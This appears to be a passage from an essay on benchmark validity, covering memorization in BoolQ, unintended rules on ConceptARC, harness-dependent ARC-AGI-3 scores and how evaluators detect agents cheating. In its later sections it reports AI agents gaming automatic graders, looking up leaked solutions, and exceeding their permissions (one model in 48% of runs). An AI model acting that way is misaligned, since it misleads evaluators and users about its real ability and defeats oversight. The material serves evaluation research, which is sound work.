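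Here is how it might go for BoolQ. The intended inference is that models with higher BoolQ scores are better at understanding short factual paragraphs. It depends on three smaller inferences, each with its own conditions:

1. **Generalization.** The ranking would be the same on new items of the same kind. This requires that the models haven't seen the test items, and that the items are a large enough random sample.
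2. **Extrapolation.** The ranking would be similar on other tests of reading paragraphs, including tests with other question formats.
3. **Conceptualization.** BoolQ captures what matters about reading. In particular, the models must need the paragraphs.

BoolQ has been public since 2019, so recent models may have trained on its answers, which makes the evidence for generalization doubtful. Testing the models on new questions collected in the same way would help check this. To check extrapolation, a tester could compare the BoolQ ranking with rankings from other reading tests.

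The third inference is the one that recall threatens. Suppose two models take the test with and without the paragraphs, and that guessing gives 50%:

| | Without paragraphs | With paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 90% |
| Model B | 60% | 88% |

If each model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, A knows 60% of the answers and B knows 20%. Suppose both also use what they know when they have the paragraphs. Then, in every 100 questions, A gets right 30 of the 40 it didn't already know (75%), and B gets right 68 of the 80 it didn't know (85%). B seems to be the better reader, although A has the higher score.

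These figures make the original inference unsafe, but they don't prove that B reads better. The questions that A can't answer from memory may be harder, and A may use the paragraphs even for questions it can answer from memory. A fairer comparison would use questions about events that happened after both models' training data was collected.

In the fourth step, the tester could restrict the claim to reading about unfamiliar facts and rank the models on recent events only. Or the tester could keep the original scores and claim only that A answers people's yes/no questions slightly more accurately when given a relevant paragraph. The second claim would help a company building a search assistant, but not a law firm that needs a model to read contracts it has never seen.

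Freiesleben and Zezulka reach a similar compromise about ImageNet, a test of image classification. When other researchers rebuilt its test set by the same method, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The rankings also held on several other image datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is much better evidence of which models classify images best than of how often they will be wrong.

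*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that claims about an ability like reasoning require a testable theory of how that ability relates to others. Freiesleben and Zezulka also ask for a theory in such cases, but admit that providing one is harder than asking for it.

### Do precise statements make a test less useful?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that users and policymakers want to know about a system's mathematical ability, not how it does on any particular maths benchmark. Saying that GSM8K measures performance on grade-school word problems may therefore seem accurate but not very helpful.

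A vaguer statement would add no information and would hide the assumptions that connect word problems to mathematics in general. A precise statement of what a test measures still lets other people reuse the test for something else, if they justify the new use. HELM could still have used BoolQ to measure bias, but it would have had to explain how.

ImageNet is a better example for the objection. Researchers learned only after years of use that its rankings of models carried over to other datasets, and a cautious early statement might have discouraged them from adopting it. This is a reason to let authors describe wider uses as hopes that still need evidence, but not to let them present those hopes as what the test already measures.

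Precision has another drawback for concepts like fairness. People disagree about what fairness requires, and a popular benchmark can make one answer standard without anyone having argued for it. Subramonian and colleagues ask authors to consider how their benchmark might limit progress to a single conception of the task. An author can do this and still be precise by naming the conception the benchmark uses and some that it leaves out.

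### Redefining the construct after a shortcut is found

Suppose critics show that models can answer most of BoolQ without the paragraphs, and its authors reply that it was always a test of question answering. Answering without the paragraphs would then no longer count as a shortcut, although no item or score has changed. If authors can always restate the construct in this way, construct statements seem to offer little protection.

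The fourth step of a validity argument also changes the claim after the evidence is in, and Freiesleben and Zezulka expect researchers to go through the steps several times. But that step limits the claim to what the evidence supports. "Answers yes/no questions accurately when given a relevant paragraph" stays very close to what BoolQ's scores record. "Question answering" is a much broader claim, since most questions don't have yes/no answers and most people who ask one don't supply a paragraph. Changing BoolQ's construct to question answering would avoid the criticism that the test rewards an irrelevant skill, but it would invite the criticism that the test covers too little of the new construct.

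A change of construct can still be an honest correction. A revised BoolQ paper might say that the second reading was intended all along, and the words "naturally occurring" would give that claim some support. Keeping the old statement next to the new one and listing which earlier conclusions no longer hold would show good faith. The best evidence would be a prediction that could fail, for example that models will rank the same on BoolQ as on a fresh set of many kinds of questions without paragraphs.

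The same standards should apply when authors make a construct stricter after a model succeeds, as the Winograd authors arguably did. If they rule out word association only afterwards, they should explain why the old test allowed it, and preferably offer a new test whose results could still prove them wrong.

A term can change meaning without any one author redefining it. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that SQuAD, the 2016 dataset whose answers are phrases from a passage, shifted what researchers meant by "question answering" from an open-ended search for information to answering questions about a supplied text. Papers written before and after that change could both report progress in question answering while describing different abilities.

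## Does the idea of a shortcut apply to general-purpose models judged by results?

A company choosing a model may not care which ability a benchmark measures, however precisely that ability is defined. It wants to know whether the model will fix its software or answer its customers correctly. If the answers are right, objecting to how the model reached them may seem pointless.

### The case for judging by results alone

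The idea of a shortcut comes from models that researchers trained for one task. When a small network sorted stars from moons by their position, it was clear what it should have learned instead. Developers build today's general-purpose models to be useful for almost anything, not specifically to answer BoolQ questions or resolve the pronouns in Winograd schemas. A benchmark author who calls a model's method unintended may therefore be describing only their own expectations.

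Most users want the right answer and will accept any reliable way of getting it, whether from a model or a person. A software engineer who finds that a newer version of a program already fixes a bug should usually install it rather than write the fix again. Checking a dose in a reference book doesn't make someone a worse doctor. A test that forbids looking things up therefore imposes a handicap that few employers would.

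Mathematics provides the clearest example. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, so its validity doesn't depend on whether the model found it by insight, by exhaustive search or by adapting a partly memorized paper.

People also use shortcuts. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability. Many students guess from the answer options, and critics should take that into account when they mark down a model for doing the same.

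### What a right answer leaves open

A proof is an unusual result because nobody needs to extrapolate from it. A benchmark score is a sample, and people use it to predict how a model will do on other work. Take a coding benchmark in which 40% of the bugs have fixes posted online. Model A finds all of those fixes and repairs half of the other bugs by itself, while model B looks nothing up and repairs 65% of all the bugs. Their scores are

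model A: (0.4 × 100) + (0.6 × 50) = 70%

model B: 65%

At a company whose code is private, there are no posted fixes to find, so A's success rate falls to 50% while B's stays at 65%.

Someone who judges by results can accept all of this. They can say that A's method is unreliable at this company, which is a fact about results, and that a company using only public software should still choose A. That seems right. Many complaints about shortcuts are predictions that a cue will be missing later, and testers can check them by measuring how often the cue is present where the model will be used.

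Some users need a model to reach its answers in a particular way, however reliable other ways are. An appeal court normally decides from the trial record, so a lawyer needs statements that the record supports. A true statement from the model's memory is no use if the record doesn't support it. The lawyer could make this support part of the result by requiring a page reference for every statement. A model might then write from memory and look for references afterwards, but the lawyer has little reason to mind if the cited pages support the statements.

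Other ways of reaching an answer can't be detected from the answer itself. A bank that may not consider applicants' religion can't tell from a list of sensible lending decisions whether the model considered it. Similarly, a doctor who wants an X-ray reading to be separate evidence from the patient's history can't tell from the reading alone whether the model used that history.

If a set of puzzles has a name like "reasoning" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), readers will also take the score as evidence of that ability. A company can avoid questions about its model's method by reporting only how many puzzles the model solved, but then it can't claim that the score shows the ability in the name.

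### Could the wrong process keep giving right answers?

In the coding example, A's method eventually failed. Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a method that never fails. Programmers give a machine every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass the Turing test, but Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

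Nobody could build this machine. Even if only two words could sensibly come next at each of 1,000 points in a conversation, the programmers would have to store 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, conversations. For Block's argument, the machine only has to be possible in principle, because the argument is about what intelligence is.

Levesque, who later proposed the Winograd schemas, used the problem of size to argue in the other direction. *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) replies to John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies in it by following a rulebook. Levesque replaces the Chinese with sums of twenty ten-digit numbers. A person who couldn't add could give the right totals by looking them up in a complete list, so right behaviour can in principle come from the wrong process. But the list would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are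 atoms in the universe. A book small enough to exist would have to contain a method of adding, and anyone who memorised that method and could carry it out would have learned to add.

Levesque's argument is more useful to testers than Block's, because real models have limited storage. If a model gets the right answer across a huge and unpredictable range of problems, it must be using something more general than a list of stored answers. Most benchmarks are much too small to rule out such a list. The answers to 1,000 questions fit in a tiny file, and many benchmarks have been public for years.

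A general method can still differ from the one people use. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a model's way of doing something because people do it differently. A pocket calculator adds in binary, which people rarely do, but we don't call its method a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf also point out that models can be "wrong for the wrong reasons", when an unrelated difficulty hides an ability that the model has.

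### Right grids from unintended rules

Requiring a humanlike process is easier to justify when the construct is defined to include one. François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles published in 2019, to measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

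Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested whether models solve such puzzles in the intended way. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked three models for the finished grid and the rule behind it, and compared the rules with those people had written in an earlier study. They then sorted the rules into three groups: intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, and incorrect.

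In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of the input. The models received the grids as text, with an arbitrary number for each colour. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often and return the second smallest, which produced the right answer. For a row coded 1, 4, 7, both this rule and the intended one give 4. But if the middle colour's code is changed to 9, the intended rule gives 9 and Claude's gives 7.

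| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

The model o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but it gave both a correct grid and the intended rule on only about 55% of the puzzles. The figure for people is somewhere between 54% and 68%, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that went with people's correct grids. People probably did better on this measure, though that depends on a fair number of the unclassified rules being the intended ones.

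The comparison was also uneven because the models could build a rule from the numbers that stood for colours, while people saw the puzzles as pictures without those codes. Beger and colleagues reply that earlier claims about models' humanlike reasoning relied on the same text format. That is a good answer to those claims, but it doesn't tell us how people would respond if they were given the puzzles as numbers.

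A model may not have used its stated rule to find the answer. The rule and the grid agreed in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, which makes the rules reasonable evidence, but the model could still have made up a rule to fit its answer. When the researchers ran each model three times on a smaller set of puzzles, the classification of its rule stayed the same in only 54% to 56% of cases, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single example.

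When the models received the puzzles as pictures, scoring only the grids had the opposite effect. o3's accuracy fell to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the puzzles. Gemini got 5.8% of the grids right and stated 23.5% of the rules correctly. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, for example, which is the sort of unrelated difficulty Millière and Rathkopf had in mind.

### Do newer models do better?

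These three models are now old, and Beger and colleagues didn't test later ones. The closest follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts. The new puzzles can't have been in the models' training data, unlike the originals, which have been public since 2023. Each new puzzle has ten test grids, so a rule that works by coincidence has more chances to fail.

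Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight freely downloadable language models, got 63.5% of the test grids right, but no model got all ten of a puzzle's test grids right on as many as 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen had either found a puzzle's rule and always applied it correctly or missed it and always failed, it would have got all ten right on about 63% of the puzzles. If it had had the same, independent chance of success on every grid, the figure would have been about 1%. The real figure lies between these two, which implies that Qwen got at least half of the grids right on average in the puzzles it didn't fully solve.

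This pattern could come from a rule that fits only some grids, or from the right rule applied carelessly, which Beger and colleagues had also seen. Mondorf and colleagues didn't score stated rules, so their results can't show how common each problem was. In the models' internal activity, they found that puzzles clustered more by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by concepts like "inside and outside". This grouping differs from the designers' but isn't obviously worse.

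None of these models is close to the best available in late 2026. The most relevant evidence about the best models comes from ARC's latest successor.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in as few actions as possible. According to the paper, the benchmark measures "fluid adaptive efficiency on novel tasks", and people can solve every game.

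A model plays through a harness, software that passes it each frame of the game and determines what information it retains. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer's model, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter, introduced later, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
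|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the others from Faisal's report. Fable leads Argon by more than 30 points on the only harness used for both, but comparing Fable's 81.2% with Argon's 97.5% would make Argon seem much better.

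In July, OpenAI had argued for a change of setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), explaining that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the history grew too long. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in its own products, since those best match real use. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that it avoids such settings in its official scores to keep the comparison fair.

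The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the score to the harness. But the adapter doesn't reveal any solutions, and a weaker model with similar settings scored far below 99.9%. Playing through the standard harness is a little like a chess game in which a new player takes over after every move, with only a page of notes. A low score with the standard harness might mean that the model can't work out the games, or that its notes are bad.

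GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the notes caused the higher scores. It scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter at every level of reasoning effort, and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness. It could evidently work out nearly all of the games as long as it kept track of its own thinking.

Whether to count that against the model depends on the construct. The phrase "fluid adaptive efficiency" doesn't specify whether it includes deciding what to write down. ARC Prize has since explained that it uses the standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and that it expects a future AGI to succeed under them. The adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Someone choosing a product would probably want that score, because the product will have those features.

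ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third setup, where it could write and run its own code. Astra built a maze solver for one game, then added routines for fighting guards and predicting patrols. This looks like excellent work, but the people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

Even a perfect score supports only a limited claim. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but not AGI, because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) agrees that success on the benchmark isn't proof of AGI "despite the name", and thinks the key question is how robustly Astra will be able to model new environments. Testing Astra on more games of the same kind would not answer that question.

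### Two ways to define cheating

An agent, a model that can use tools over many steps, has more ways to produce a result than a model answering a single question. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST searched its old test records for agents that had succeeded improperly. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is "intended to measure" and how testers have implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. By this definition, an agent can cheat without being dishonest, even if no rule forbids what it did.

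They describe two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that improperly gives away the solution. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without fulfilling the task's purpose. On CAISI's version of one security benchmark, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded by cheating. If those runs would otherwise have failed, counting them as successes would have inflated the average score by at least 4.8 percentage points. On two other benchmarks, the rate of successful cheating was 0.3% or less.

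Upgrading a program to a version that already contains the fix counts as contamination under this definition, though it was sensible for the engineer. Both judgments can be right because the engineer's job was to get rid of the bug, while the test is meant to measure whether a model can repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

Grader gaming is harder to defend by pointing to results, because the program is still broken and only the score has improved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user wanted. Judging a model by its results requires a grader that can identify the results people want.

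One could instead define cheating as breaking a rule. The test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* comes close to this definition, giving a model a difficult or impossible task and recording whether it exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Exceeding permissions counts as a failure even if the model gains nothing from it.

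A definition based on rules tells the model in advance what is forbidden, and testers can check a record against a list. But it works only if the rules are right. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes cases where CAISI's own rules were too loose or too strict. On one security benchmark, CAISI hadn't told models not to look up published answers. On another, it had forbidden them to look up "any additional information" about a weakness, even though it thought they could reasonably download the software's source code, as a human researcher would.

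CAISI's definition requires testers to know what a task is meant to measure, which can be hard to tell from a record. CAISI's AI reviewers kept flagging legitimate solutions until they received write-ups of the intended ones. Write-ups have a drawback too, because a model may use the skill that a task is meant to measure but solve the task in a way the task's author never thought of. Such a solution isn't cheating under CAISI's definition.

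CAISI has since rewritten its rules to match its intentions, and recommends that testers mark violations as failures. The two definitions then match for every method the testers have foreseen, but can still differ for methods they haven't.

Much can depend on unwritten expectations, such as whether a model may use the internet. CAISI ran one coding benchmark with internet access while other testers ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading their records. It now runs coding tests offline and allows limited access in security tests, though it accepts that full access may be the most realistic condition for some tasks.

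### Three faults that can occur separately

Bypassing the construct, breaking a rule and failing to transfer often occur together, though each can occur alone. For example, a model that looks up published answers after being told not to has bypassed the skill and broken a rule, and it will probably do worse on unpublished problems.

| Case | Bypasses the construct | Breaks a rule | Fails to transfer |
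|---|---|---|---|
| A model achieves the required outcome by a generic attack, when no rule says it must use the specified weakness | Yes | No | No |
| A model inspects source code despite an over-broad ban, then exploits the weakness by its own work | No | Yes | No |
| A model solves a puzzle by the intended rule when it is in text, but fails when it is a picture | No | No | Yes |

CAISI found the first case in its records. The prompt hadn't told models that they must use the specified weakness, and the automatic scoring accepted the outcome. A generic method doesn't depend on one target, so it may well work on new tasks of the same kind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* requires a shortcut to fail under more demanding conditions, so its definition might not cover this case, and anyone who looked only at results could miss it too. The score is still poor evidence that the model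 can exploit a particular weakness, and testers have to fix the task or its scoring.

The second case is hypothetical, but it follows from CAISI's old rule. Failing the model would understate its skill at security research, while passing it would overlook its disobedience. A tester could report its skill and its disobedience separately, and then correct the rule.

The third case must have happened often with o3. It solved about 265 of the 480 puzzles by the intended rule when they were given as text, but only 140 by any rule when they were given as pictures. So on at least 125 puzzles, it found the intended rule and the right grid in text but got the picture version wrong. Rewriting the text puzzles or adding rules wouldn't help, because o3 already solved these puzzles as intended in text, so a tester who wants to make a claim about pictures has to test the model on pictures.
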